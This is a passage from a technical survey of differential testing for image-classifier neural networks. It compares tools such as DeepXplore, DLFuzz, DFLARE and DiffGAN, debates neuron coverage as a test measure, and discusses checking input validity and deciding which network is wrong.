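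For a more direct test, Pei and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 MNIST images with the coverage part switched off (λ₂ = 0) and on (λ₂ = 1), and repeated this three times. They measured diversity by the L1 distance between each disagreement image and its starting image, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels.

| Run | Average L1 distance, λ₂ = 0 → 1 | Neuron coverage (%) | Disagreements found |
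|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 69.4 → 70.6 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 66.7 → 67.8 | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 68.9 → 70.2 | 734 → 658 |

With the coverage term, the L1 distance rose by 7 to 30 per cent and the number of disagreements fell by 10 to 14 per cent. Pei and colleagues accept this trade because they want varied disagreements rather than many with one cause. But the L1 distance is a doubtful measure of variety, because it compares each image with its own starting image, not with the other images found. Under the lighting rule, a larger distance mostly means that the search made the image brighter or darker. The experiment shows that the coverage term leads to larger changes, but not whether it leads to more kinds of fault.

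### The dispute over neuron coverage

DeepXplore's coverage measure started a line of research and soon drew criticism. One complaint is that full coverage is too easy to reach. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, cite experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons, and they observed that some faulty behaviour was still undiscovered after coverage reached 100 per cent. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as activated. At a threshold of 0.75, the whole MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered only 57.7 per cent of LeNet-1's neurons. But when Pei and colleagues left out the layers whose neurons were hardest to activate, DeepXplore reached full coverage on the digit networks with nine starting images in less than eight seconds.

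Coverage also doesn't measure which combinations of neurons have been activated. Suppose one neuron responds to rain and another to darkness. A single photograph of a rainy night activates both, so a tester who wants only coverage has no reason to add a dry night or a rainy day, even if the network fails on one of them.

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) questioned the link between coverage and faults. Coverage criteria divide the possible states of a network into regions and score a test set by how many it reaches. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples throughout these regions, while natural inputs were very sparse. If faults are everywhere, a new region is no more likely to contain one than a region already tested. They concluded that the faults earlier researchers had credited to high coverage more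 likely came from searches designed to fool the network.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, cite experiments in which higher neuron coverage made inputs less natural and sometimes coincided with fewer detected faults. The experimenters changed two standard attacks to activate more neurons as well. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the attacks' success rate, only two were both strong and positive. Maximising coverage could also make a test set less diverse. In a trial with equal numbers of each digit, 45 per cent of the network's answers became 8, because images of 8s tended to activate the most neurons and the search made other digits resemble them.

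A defender of coverage can reply that these experiments judge it by the wrong standard. Kim and colleagues distinguish coverage from the ability to reveal faults, since a test set can have either without the other. A set made up entirely of rare, difficult cases, for example, may find many faults and still cover little. They also object that nearly all studies of coverage use adversarial examples as the faults, although ordinary images can cause errors and developers can make mistakes in a network's code and training settings. A weak correlation between coverage and the success of an attack does not show whether coverage helps to find these other faults.

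The fixed threshold is crude, but it ensures that adding a test never reduces neuron coverage and that the order of the tests doesn't affect it. Kim and colleagues show that NLC, a 2023 measure based on how much neurons' outputs vary, lacks these properties. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so the larger test set gets a lower score. NLC's designers avoid this by counting a test only if it raises the score, but then the order matters, and reshuffling the same images changed the result by up to 10.42 per cent.

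Yan et al. (2020) found that structural coverage and measures that do not use a network's structure complement each other, and they identified situations in which existing measures are useful. This supports using coverage as one source of information among several, a smaller role than it has in DeepXplore, where it determines when the search stops.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers and linked a small drop in publications in 2021 to growing scepticism about coverage. Research picked up again from 2022 with new criteria, many of which track layers or paths through the network rather than single neurons. But the survey found no consensus on how to evaluate a criterion, and it lists how structural coverage relates to the aims of testing as an open problem. It names only eight studies that examined what coverage guidance contributes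 to generating inputs. Most of the field's evidence also comes from image datasets and convolutional networks, so even a clear result might not apply to other kinds of model.

DeepXplore's search for disagreements works whether or not neuron coverage is a useful measure. If a tester sets λ₂, the weight on coverage, to 0, the search still separates the networks, and in the MNIST experiment it found more disagreements that way. Whether networks disagree depends only on their outputs, not on which neurons were active. Pushing two networks apart is also a directed search, which is what Li and colleagues credit for the faults found. Without coverage, however, the tester needs another way to avoid collecting the same fault many times, such as varied starting inputs, and another rule for when to stop, such as a fixed amount of computing time.

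### DLFuzz: comparing a network with itself

DeepXplore also needs a second network, which may be hard to find. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) removes this requirement by comparing one network's answers before and after a very small change to the input, so the original image replaces the second network as the reference. If a change too small to see switches the network's answer from 9 to 4, at least one of the two answers should be wrong.

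The method borrows from fuzzing, in which a tester repeatedly alters inputs to a program and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. DLFuzz climbs the gradient of

obj = Σᵢ cᵢ − c + λ · Σ nᵢ

where c is the network's confidence in its original answer, the cᵢ are its confidences in the next most likely classes, and the nᵢ are the outputs of neurons it wants to activate. By default it uses four alternative classes and ten neurons. Lowering c while raising its closest rivals pushes the image towards the nearest boundaries. After each change, DLFuzz checks the answer and saves the image if the answer is different. It also keeps altered images that increase neuron coverage and lie very close to the original, and uses them as new starting points, so one photograph can produce several finds.

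Guo, Jiang and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on DeepXplore's six networks for digits and photographs, using 20 starting images for each network. On average, DLFuzz found 338.59 per cent more inputs that changed an answer, and it took 20.11 per cent less time to find each one. Its changes to the images were 89.82 per cent smaller, and its neuron coverage was 2.86 per cent higher. On ResNet50, however, DLFuzz took 16.7 seconds per input and DeepXplore took 10.5, because choosing among some 94,000 neurons is slow.

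The comparison favours DLFuzz partly because DLFuzz can collect several finds from the same image. On the digit networks, DeepXplore had 20 finds from 20 images, which is the most it can produce if it stops at the first disagreement for each image. The VGG-16 result is better evidence for DLFuzz, which had 89 finds against DeepXplore's 13, because DeepXplore failed on some of those photographs. The two tools' changes differ in size because DeepXplore makes visible changes deliberately. The comparison also used only 20 images per network, which is a small sample.

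Coverage does not clearly explain the gains either. Guo, Jiang and colleagues tried four ways of choosing neurons, including one that favoured neurons activated often and one that favoured neurons activated rarely. All four performed about equally well.

DLFuzz does not need a second network, and it can also find some errors that networks share. If the same small change makes two networks misread a 9 as a 4, comparing their answers with each other misses the error because they still agree. DLFuzz can detect it by comparing one network's answers before and after the change.

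However, the tester can no longer make the visible changes that a second network allows. DLFuzz also misses errors that persist through every small change, such as those a network may learn from mislabelled data. A network with different training might disagree on these inputs immediately.

DLFuzz can also report a fault when a changed answer is correct. Even a perfect classifier has to switch from 4 to 9 somewhere, so a small change to an image near that boundary can correctly change its answer. DLFuzz could therefore report a fault in each of two perfect classifiers, even though they would never disagree on an input with one right answer. Such false reports should be rare when the starting images are clear, since those images are far from the point where a person would change the label. Guo, Jiang and colleagues checked all 366 of their generated images by hand and found none that had become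 a different digit or object.

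## Searching when only the outputs are visible

DeepXplore and DLFuzz follow gradients, so they need a network's weights and software that can compute gradients from them. A black-box search works without either by changing an input, running the networks on the result and using their outputs to decide what to try next.

Testers often have to search using only a network's outputs. A company that offers a network as a remote service usually keeps the weights secret and returns only answers. Tian and colleagues point out that on phones, software such as TensorFlow Lite discards intermediate results to save time and gives the tester no way to request them. Some compressed networks have no usable gradient, because their weights are integers, which cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. Tian and colleagues illustrate this with y = x³ in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks. PyTorch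 gives the correct gradient of 12 when x is 2.0, but stops with an error when x is the integer 2.

### Evolving an input towards uncertainty

*DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) compares networks with their quantised copies. A copy's decision boundary runs close to the original's, so an input that falls between the two is near both, where two classes have almost the same score. DiffChaser therefore searches for inputs that one network scores this way and checks whether the other predicts a different class.

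It measures uncertainty by the gap between the two highest logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. This gap equals ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities, so a tester who sees only probabilities can still calculate it. Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 give a gap of 0.85, while 0.51 and 0.49 give 0.04. The search is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far:

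1. It makes 1,000 versions of a starting image by adding random noise, with a limit on how far any pixel may change.
2. It runs the networks on every version and stops if one of them is a disagreement input.
3. It keeps the version with the smallest gap and replaces each of the others with a mixture of two parents, taking some pixels from each. It picks the parents by holding small contests in which the smallest gap wins.
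4. It changes some pixels of each new version at random and returns to step 2.

If the tester can see both networks' scores, half of the versions evolve towards uncertainty in one network and half in the other. If the tester can see only one network's scores, all the versions evolve towards uncertainty in that network, and the tester needs only the final answers of the other.

Xie and colleagues gave each tool 120 seconds for each of 100 starting images. When a copy stored at least half of its weights with 16 bits instead of 32, DiffChaser found a disagreement for every image. When only 1 per cent of the weights had changed, it still succeeded with 82 to 95 per cent of the images. DeepXplore never succeeded with more than 21 per cent, although it could use gradients. Some of this difference may arise because DiffChaser can alter every pixel separately, while DeepXplore's rules for changing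 images are much stricter.

Xie and colleagues also converted networks to the formats that phones use, without compressing them. The conversion should not affect the answers, yet DiffChaser found disagreements for 4 to 18 per cent of the starting images with TensorFlow Lite and 85 to 100 per cent with CoreML, Apple's equivalent. They suspect differences in how the platforms implement the network or round its numbers. A black-box test can find such faults because it runs the software that users will run.

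DiffChaser's measure is limited because it never compares the two networks. Suppose both networks assign probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to the top two classes of one image. For a second image, the original assigns 0.95 and 0.05, while the copy assigns 0.60 and 0.40. DiffChaser ranks the first image higher because the gap is smaller, even though the networks' outputs are identical. The second image is more promising because the copy is much closer than the original to predicting a different class.

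### Rewarding differences and new outputs

DFLARE, the tool that Tian and colleagues built for compressed networks, compares the outputs directly. It works on one image at a time. In each round it alters the best image so far with one of six operators, which add noise, change random pixels or blur the image. If the networks' answers now differ, the search ends. Otherwise DFLARE calculates a fitness score for the new image and keeps it if the score is at least as high as the old one. The score is

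H(x) = 1,000 × |p_f(x) − p_g(x)| + O(x)

where p_f(x) and p_g(x) are the two networks' confidence in the answer they share. O(x) is 1 if the search has not yet seen a similar pair of outputs and 0 if it has. Tian and colleagues added this bonus because an unfamiliar pair of outputs may mean that the image has activated a different part of a network. The bonus is worth as much as a difference of 0.001 in confidence, so it matters only when two images are almost tied.

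DFLARE also favours operators that have worked before. It ranks them by how often each has raised the score, then proposes one at random. It always accepts an operator that ranks higher than the last one used, and accepts one that ranks d places lower with probability (5/6)^d. After using the best operator, for example, it accepts the third-best with probability 0.69 and the worst with probability 0.40. This is a form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard sampling method that favours some options without excluding the rest.

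Tian and colleagues tested DFLARE and DiffChaser on 21 pairs, each a network and a compressed copy of it. They used 500 starting images per pair, allowed 180 seconds per image and repeated the experiment five times. DFLARE found a disagreement from every image. It needed on average about 25 queries (each running both networks on one image) and 0.52 seconds, compared with about 3,643 queries and 52 seconds for DiffChaser.

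The last column below shows a version of DFLARE without the bonus for new outputs. Each range covers the averages for the different pairs.

| Dataset (pairs) | Queries, DFLARE | Queries, DiffChaser | Success, DiffChaser (%) | Success, DFLARE without the bonus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (8) | 18–117 | 5,812–6,663 | 98.1–99.7 | 39.4–93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 4–30 | 1,511–2,761 | 74.1–99.9 | 99.0–100 |
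| ImageNet (3) | 19–34 | 1,702–2,030 | 12.0–21.1 | 48.2–87.4 |

Tian and colleagues argue that DiffChaser's failures occur because it ignores the difference between the networks. The results for photographs support this, but on all eight MNIST pairs, a search guided only by the difference in confidence failed more often than DiffChaser. Both networks are probably almost certain about a clear digit, so the difference is close to zero and can't guide the search. DiffChaser's poor results on ImageNet may also have a simpler cause. With 1,000 images in each generation, 1,700 to 2,030 queries are enough for only about two generations, so the search may have run out of time before evolution could help.

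Although the bonus has a small weight, DFLARE needed about 55 times as many queries on average without it. Near-ties must be common when a network is compared with its own copy, and the bonus keeps the search moving through them. The Metropolis–Hastings rule matters much less. Choosing operators at random took only 5 per cent more queries, which is unsurprising because the rule still accepts the worst operator 40 per cent of the time.

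The number of queries needed to find a disagreement can also indicate how much two networks differ. Tian and colleagues changed between 10 and 50 per cent of the weights in three networks, and the more weights they changed, the fewer queries DFLARE needed (the correlation was about −0.97 for each network). They then made 13 compressed copies of a VGG-16, each with some weights removed (pruned) from a different layer. All the copies scored between 86.24 and 86.37 per cent on CIFAR-10, so accuracy was no basis for choosing between them. But disagreements were hardest to find for copies with one of the last layers pruned, so they recommend choosing one of those. This is reasonable if the copy will be used on noisy and blurred images, the only kinds that DFLARE produces.

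### Searching among generated images

Aghababaeyan and colleagues search the images that a generative adversarial network (GAN) can produce, because they want new content, and adding noise or blur to a photograph of a cat cannot produce a different cat. A GAN consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. After training, nearby latent vectors usually give similar images, so a search can change the numbers instead of the pixels.

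Their tool, DiffGAN, trains its GAN on the test set and on rotated, shifted, sheared, blurred, and brightened or darkened copies of the same images. It then starts with 100 latent vectors of 100 numbers each, drawn at random between −1 and 1. In every generation it creates the images, runs both classifiers on them and saves each disagreement input. It gives each image two scores:

- Divergence is the measure described earlier, which adds 1 to the Euclidean distance for a disagreement.
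- Diversity is the cosine distance from the image to the most similar earlier find. To save time, DiffGAN groups similar finds and compares the image with one representative of each group.

The genetic algorithm NSGA-II selects vectors using both scores, without adding them together. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Suppose three images have divergence and diversity scores of (1.6, 0.10), (1.2, 0.30) and (1.1, 0.20). The second dominates the third, but neither of the first two dominates the other, so NSGA-II ranks both of them above the third. This keeps some images on which the networks diverge strongly and others that are unusual.

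DiffGAN creates new vectors by blending two parent vectors. At each position, one child gets ½[(1 + β)v₁ + (1 − β)v₂] and the other gets the same expression with the parents swapped, where β is random. If the parents have 0.5 and −0.3 in some position and β is 0.8, the children get 0.42 and −0.22. DiffGAN also adds small random changes to some of the numbers. When the time is up, it filters out images that look unrealistic.

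Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared DiffGAN with DRfuzz, a tool that alters existing images to find faults introduced by an update. They adapted DRfuzz to save every disagreement, then ran both tools for one, two and three hours on their eight pairs of separately trained classifiers. DiffGAN found about four times as many disagreement inputs on average, ranging from 1.5 times as many on one MNIST pair to almost nine times as many on one CIFAR-10 pair. A larger share of its inputs were also valid. The time limits exclude training and tuning the GAN, though one GAN can be reused for every pair of networks for the same task.

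They also ran the search for an hour with each score alone, on two pairs of CIFAR-10 models. Geometric diversity uses features from a VGG-16 to measure how different 1,000 inputs are from each other, chosen at random from those the search found.

| Score guiding the search | Finds, first pair | Geometric diversity | Finds, second pair | Geometric diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence only | 109,146 | 739 | 90,811 | 893 |
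| Diversity only | 14,538 | 2,656 | 11,746 | 2,652 |
| Both | 80,700 | 2,397 | 62,596 | 2,396 |

Divergence alone produced the most finds, but they were repetitive. Using both scores produced about a quarter to a third fewer finds but recovered most of the variety. The diversity figures are probably logarithms, because some are negative, so 2,397 does not mean three times as much variety as 739.

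The experiment did not compare the search with latent vectors chosen at random, so it is unclear how many of the 80,700 finds the generator would have produced without the search. The first pair of networks disagreed on 1,993 of the 10,000 ordinary test images. If the generated images were similar to the test images, random sampling would produce a disagreement about once in every five attempts.

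### Moving part of the way to another class

Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, replace repeated searching with a single step. Their tool, LATTE, uses a VQ-VAE, a generative model with an encoder that compresses an image into a latent code and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. To test two digit classifiers, LATTE might take an image of a 4 on which they agree and an anchor image from another class, such as a 9. It encodes both and moves the code of the 4 towards that of the 9, by default three-tenths of the way. It then replaces each part of the new code with the nearest entry in a codebook of 512 learned patterns, which helps keep the image realistic, and decodes the result.

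One starting image can produce many tests because each anchor gives a different direction. LATTE chooses its steps without using the networks' outputs, so it can create a large batch of tests and run the networks on all of them at once.

Duan and colleagues generated 10,000 images with LATTE and with two earlier tools that also search latent codes. SINVAD was designed to look for the boundary of a single network, while CIT4DNN systematically tries combinations of latent features. The last column gives the most disagreements the networks could have on 10,000 ordinary test images, calculated from their accuracies.

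| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE | Maximum on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 | 229 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 | 1,418 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 | 826 |

The inputs LATTE found were also more varied. Duan and colleagues counted the different pairs of conflicting answers, such as "4 and 9" or "1 and 7", out of the 45 possible with ten classes. LATTE produced the most pairs on every dataset, even when they compared the same number of inputs from each tool. However, they compared whole tools with different generators, so the gain may not come entirely from the anchors.

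Two classifiers that are each about 99 per cent accurate on ordinary digits disagreed on more than a quarter of LATTE's images. This high rate is a reason for caution. Some of the images may expose real weaknesses, but an image partway from a 4 to a 9 may have no right answer. Larger steps produced more disagreements but moved the images further from their originals, and beyond halfway the images increasingly resembled the anchor. Duan and colleagues chose a step of three-tenths as a compromise. Their comparison of how far LATTE and other tools move images from the originals covered only the tests of single networks.

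### Speech, object detection and driving

A tester can adapt a search to another kind of input by replacing the operators and the definition of a disagreement. Tian and colleagues adapted DFLARE to two versions of DeepSpeech, which turns speech into text, and their quantised copies. The new operators changed the speed, pitch, timing and volume of a recording, and any difference between the two transcripts counted as a disagreement. In one case, a copy transcribed "summed" where the original transcribed "assumed". DFLARE found disagreements for all 500 recordings and needed only six to eight queries on average, perhaps because a sentence contains many words that a model could get wrong.

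Object detectors draw a box around each object and assign it a class, so two detectors can disagree about which objects are present, what class they belong to and where the boxes go. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), a project on Indian traffic images, scores disagreement without labels. One part of the score is the standard deviation of the number of boxes the detectors draw for each class. If one detector finds three auto-rickshaws and another finds one, the standard deviation is 1. If each finds one car, but not the same one, the standard deviation is 0, so a tester should also compare the positions of the boxes.

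*Differences in Detection* (2026) avoids this problem by matching the boxes to labelled objects. It then sorts the objects by whether both detectors, only one or neither found them. Both methods examine existing images, but a search for new images could use such a score as its fitness function.

For driving systems, the test is a whole scenario. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) compares two versions of a system using an expected relation between two runs, such as that a car approaching a pedestrian should drive more slowly when visibility is worse. The search looks for a scenario and a change to it that make one version violate the relation more than the other. Suppose the car should drive at least 10 km/h slower in fog. If the old version drives 8 km/h slower and the new one only 3, they miss the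 target by 2 and 7 km/h, a difference of 5. This shows which version is worse in fog without requiring a correct speed for every moment. If both versions miss the target by 7 km/h, the difference is zero and the search does not favor the scenario, even though both are at fault.

### Why the number of finds does not rank tools

DFLARE stops at the first disagreement from each starting image, so it can find at most 500 disagreements from 500 images. DiffGAN saves every disagreement until its time runs out. Aghababaeyan and colleagues left DFLARE out of their main comparison for this reason. When they ran it repeatedly on the same images, most of the new disagreements were redundant. A large number of disagreements can also come from networks that disagree easily, a longer run or a generator that makes unclear images.

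Even with the same networks and time limit, the search that finds the most disagreements can be the least useful, as happened when DiffGAN used divergence alone. Tools can be compared more fairly by giving each the same networks, data and number of queries, counting only valid inputs, and measuring variety in samples of equal size.

The measure of variety needs checking too. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also report Shannon diversity, which they describe as an effective number of image categories. In the CIFAR-10 search guided by diversity alone, a sample of 1,000 images scores about 3.08 million, almost exactly the number of pixel values in the sample. This suggests that the measure reflects how evenly brightness is spread over the pixels. If so, 1,000 identical grey squares would get the highest possible score.

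### Choosing a search

The choice of method depends first on which outputs the tester can see. If both networks return only a final answer, LATTE's method still works, because it uses those answers only to check for disagreements. DiffChaser needs scores from at least one network, while DFLARE and DiffGAN need them from both.

For comparing a network with a compressed copy, DFLARE has the best evidence and is a sensible first choice, especially if each query costs money or runs on a slow device. The main comparisons between networks in DiffGAN and LATTE did not include compressed copies. LATTE needed only two to four queries to find each disagreement between separately trained networks, but such networks disagree more readily than a network and its copy, so this result does not show that LATTE is more efficient than DFLARE.

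The methods also need different amounts of data. DFLARE can start from a single image, so it suits a tester who has only a few examples and wants to know how the networks handle noise and blur. A tester who needs new content must have enough images to train a generator, or find one already trained for the same kind of image. The search can then find only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a 7 with a bar through it, searching its latent vectors won't show how the networks classify one.

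## Checking the inputs and deciding which network is wrong

A search can produce a very large number of disagreement inputs. DiffGAN saved about 80,000 in an hour for one pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers. To confirm that any of these reveals a fault, someone must establish that the input is valid and then decide which network, if either, gave the right answer. That decision is called adjudication.

### How invalid inputs get in

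Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, distinguish validity from realism, since an altered picture of a dog may look very strange and still obviously show a dog. Ordinary programs often check their own inputs. For example, a square-root function may reject a negative number. A classifier usually has no such check, so an animal classifier given a picture of a car will name an animal.

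Searching for disagreements increases the share of invalid inputs, because two networks are most likely to disagree on unclear inputs. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 images, of which 500 are unclear, and the networks disagree on half of the unclear images and 2 per cent of the clear ones. They then disagree on 250 unclear images and 190 clear ones, so 57 per cent of the disagreements are on unclear images, although only 5 per cent of the generated images were unclear.

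### Automatic filters

A tester who has trained a GAN can use its discriminator, which learned to distinguish generated images from real ones, as a filter. This is the only filter in DRfuzz. Aghababaeyan and colleagues add a second check to DiffGAN, based on structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. They compare each generated image with the most similar real image. To set the cut-off, they labelled 1,000 generated images by hand for each dataset, found that the invalid ones scored below 40 per cent, and rejected everything under that level. Such a filter can also reject a clear digit in a style that the real images lack.

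A third approach estimates how probable an image is, given the training data. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Their version outputs a probability distribution for each pixel instead of a single value, so they can calculate how probable the original image is under the reconstruction. Images like those in the training data get high values. For digits, they chose the threshold that best separated the VAE's values for MNIST digits, counted as valid, from its values for small pictures of clothing, counted as invalid. Each kind of error stayed below 2 per cent.

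They used this filter to examine the output of DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third tool, DeepConcolic, on eight classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers. On average, 42 per cent of the tests were invalid. DeepXplore's result depended heavily on the rule for changing the image. The filter rejected more than 90 per cent of the handwritten digits with a rectangle added and fewer than 1 per cent of those with small dark specks. It rejected 94 per cent of the images with altered lighting for one network and fewer than 1 per cent for two others.

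Invalid images also inflate neuron coverage, the measure that DeepXplore is designed to increase. In one example from Dola and colleagues, DeepXplore's valid images activated 69.2 per cent of LeNet-1's neurons, and adding its invalid images raised this to 80.8 per cent. A tester could therefore increase coverage by generating unreadable images.

Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's probability to DeepXplore's objective, so that each step also moved the image towards the training data. The new version produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for the MNIST networks and 1.6 times as many for the house-number networks, and the average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. The same VAE guided the search and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the search can satisfy the filter, but not whether people would find the images clearer.

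The choice of model also greatly affects how many images are rejected. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, another model that estimates the probability of an image, PixelCNN++ rejected every image that DLFuzz had made for the handwritten-digit networks. The VAE had rejected between 36 and 46 per cent for three of those networks and almost none for the fourth. Yet DLFuzz makes only tiny changes, and its designers checked images by hand and found none that had turned into something else.

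### What people accept

Riccio and Tonella compared two filters with human judgments of validity. For each of two digit datasets, MNIST and the house numbers of SVHN, they took 100 images from each of five generators. For ImageNet, they took 20 images from each of four generators. The digit images all began as a 5 and the ImageNet images as a pizza. Two crowd workers looked at each image and either chose a label or said that it did not belong to the task. The researchers excluded images on which the two disagreed about validity. One filter was the VAE method of Dola and colleagues. The other, SelfOracle, also uses a VAE but needs no invalid examples, because it sets its threshold from reconstruction errors on the training data. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

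| Dataset and generator | Dola and colleagues' filter accepts | SelfOracle accepts | People accept | Valid images that kept their original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepXplore | 35 | 35 | 81 | 92 |
| MNIST, DLFuzz | 37 | 85 | 100 | 99 |
| MNIST, SINVAD | 97 | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| SVHN, DeepXplore | 51 | 99 | 77 | 79 |
| SVHN, SINVAD | 100 | 100 | 90 | 9 |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 0 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
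| ImageNet, SINVAD | 100 | 100 | 60 | 83 |

Riccio and Tonella report that the filters matched human judgement 78 per cent of the time and call this a good match, but the agreement comes largely from accepting valid images. Across MNIST and ImageNet, the human raters agreed that 25 images were invalid, and both filters accepted all 25. Of DeepXplore's MNIST images, the filter from Dola and colleagues rejected 65 of the 75 that people could read and accepted all 18 that they could not.

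This is partly because the threshold was tuned to separate digits from clothing, which does little to separate readable digits from unreadable ones. The filter also reacts to harmless differences. Every MNIST image has a black background, so the VAE treats a grey one as unfamiliar, though people can read the digit easily. The filters rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers for the same reason, since it draws them as plain black-and-white outlines. On ImageNet, the filters instead accept meaningless images. Riccio and Tonella suggest that a VAE trained on such varied photographs learns enough textures and edges to reconstruct almost anything, even a random patchwork.

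Dola and colleagues point out that an image of low probability lies where there were few training examples, so nobody should expect the network to be accurate there. That is a fair reason to use the filters to sort such images into a separate group. But an image that people can read still has a right answer, so when two networks disagree about it, at least one is wrong. If the network will be used on images with grey backgrounds, those images may be the most important tests.

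The last column of the table shows a problem for anyone testing a single network. People judged 90 per cent of SINVAD's house-number images valid, but only 9 per cent of the valid ones still showed the original digit, 5. A tester who assumed that the original label still applied would have counted correct answers as failures. Differential testing does not depend on that assumption, so a 5 that has turned into a clear 1 is still a useful input, as long as the tester does not use the old label to decide which network is right.

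The best evidence on whether disagreement inputs are valid comes from a blind study by Aghababaeyan and colleagues. They ran the tools DiffGAN and DRfuzz for two hours on six pairs of networks, removed exact duplicates, and drew between 364 and 384 images at random from each tool's output for each pair. A sample of about 384 is enough to estimate a percentage to within five points with 95 per cent confidence. Three experts judged the mixed images without knowing which tool had made each one, and an image counted as valid if at least two accepted it. An MNIST image was invalid if it was blank or showed no digit, two digits, or an even blend of two digits. Agreement between the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70.

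| Pair of networks (main difference) | Valid, DiffGAN (%) | Valid, DRfuzz (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, architecture | 91 (88–94) | 82 (78–86) |
| MNIST, training data | 80 (76–83) | 79 (76–82) |
| MNIST, optimiser | 90 (87–93) | 81 (77–85) |
| MNIST, other settings | 81 (77–85) | 75 (70–79) |
| CIFAR-10, architecture | 78 (74–82) | 67 (62–71) |
| CIFAR-10, training data | 71 (66–75) | 58 (53–63) |

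DiffGAN did better for every pair, though the difference for the second pair is too small to be meaningful. Even with two filters, between 9 and 29 per cent of its images were invalid. This weakens the rule that there are at least as many errors as disagreements. If people judge 78 per cent of 1,000 disagreement inputs valid, the networks have made at least 780 errors between them, rather than at least 1,000. A tester can make this correction by checking a sample of a few hundred images.

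Stricter screening still lets through images that human reviewers reject. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) searched for images near the boundary of a single classifier. They required the classifier to be confident about each starting image and the altered image to stay very close to the original in structure and pixel values. Human reviewers then accepted 44 to 80 per cent of the MNIST images, 52 to 68 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images and at least 88 per cent of the FashionMNIST images, depending on the settings. These shares are rough, since each is based on about 25 images.

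Truncation was the setting that mattered. It pulls the generator's latent vector w towards the average vector w̄ by the formula w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄). Setting ψ = 1 leaves w unchanged, and smaller values give more typical images. Lowering ψ from 1 to 0.6 raised the number of accepted MNIST images from 11 to 20, but a measure of their variety fell by about a fifth. Adjusting the generator this way may be more effective than filtering its output afterwards, but it loses some of the unusual images that a search is supposed to find.

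### Deciding who is right

The easiest way to decide which network is wrong is to take a majority vote. Pei and colleagues used voting to automatically label the inputs that DeepXplore found, assuming that the majority is more likely to be right. Voting requires at least three networks, and it can be systematically wrong. For example, if networks A and B learned from the same data and share some mistakes, they will outvote network C on the inputs where they make the same mistake, even if C is right.

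| Which networks are wrong | Inputs | Network that the vote blames |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 20 | A |
| Only B | 20 | B |
| Only C | 30 | C |
| A and B, with the same wrong answer | 30 | C |

The vote is wrong on 30 of the 100 inputs. It attributes 60 errors to C, which made only 30, and 20 to A, which made 50. A tester who trusted the vote would conclude that C is the worst of the three, when it is the best. If the tester then retrained C on the majority's labels, C would learn the mistakes that A and B share.

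Such cases are common on difficult photographs. *I Am Going MAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that two standard ImageNet classifiers, VGG16BN and ResNet34, gave the same wrong answer on 3,149 of the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. In a majority vote on any of those images, the two would have outvoted a third network that gave the correct answer.

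Even if three networks make independent errors, a two-to-one majority between two classes is no more reliable than a single network on inputs of the same difficulty. Suppose each network is right on such inputs with probability q. The probability of a split with the majority right is 3q²(1 − q), and the probability of a split with the majority wrong is 3q(1 − q)². The majority is therefore right in a fraction q of split votes, so if each network gets 60 per cent of these inputs right, the majority is also right in 60 per cent of the splits.

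DeepXplore's search tries to change only one network's answer, so the majority will usually still give the class of the starting input. Relying on the majority vote therefore assumes that the search has not changed what the image shows. Riccio and Tonella's figures for DeepXplore, from a version modified to test one network, suggest how often this assumption holds. Among the valid images, 92 per cent of the handwritten digits and 79 per cent of the house numbers kept their original label. If the other networks still gave the original class for the rest, they would have outvoted a network that correctly gave the new one.

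Human labels avoid these problems but cost more, and people disagree too. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two raters agreed on whether an image was valid for 93 to 99 per cent of the MNIST images, depending on the generator, but for only 68 to 76 per cent of the house numbers, which are small and blurred. For SINVAD's ImageNet images, they agreed half the time. Crowd workers also need checking, so Riccio and Tonella hired only people with an approval rate above 95 per cent and put an image with an obvious answer in every survey to catch inattentive workers.

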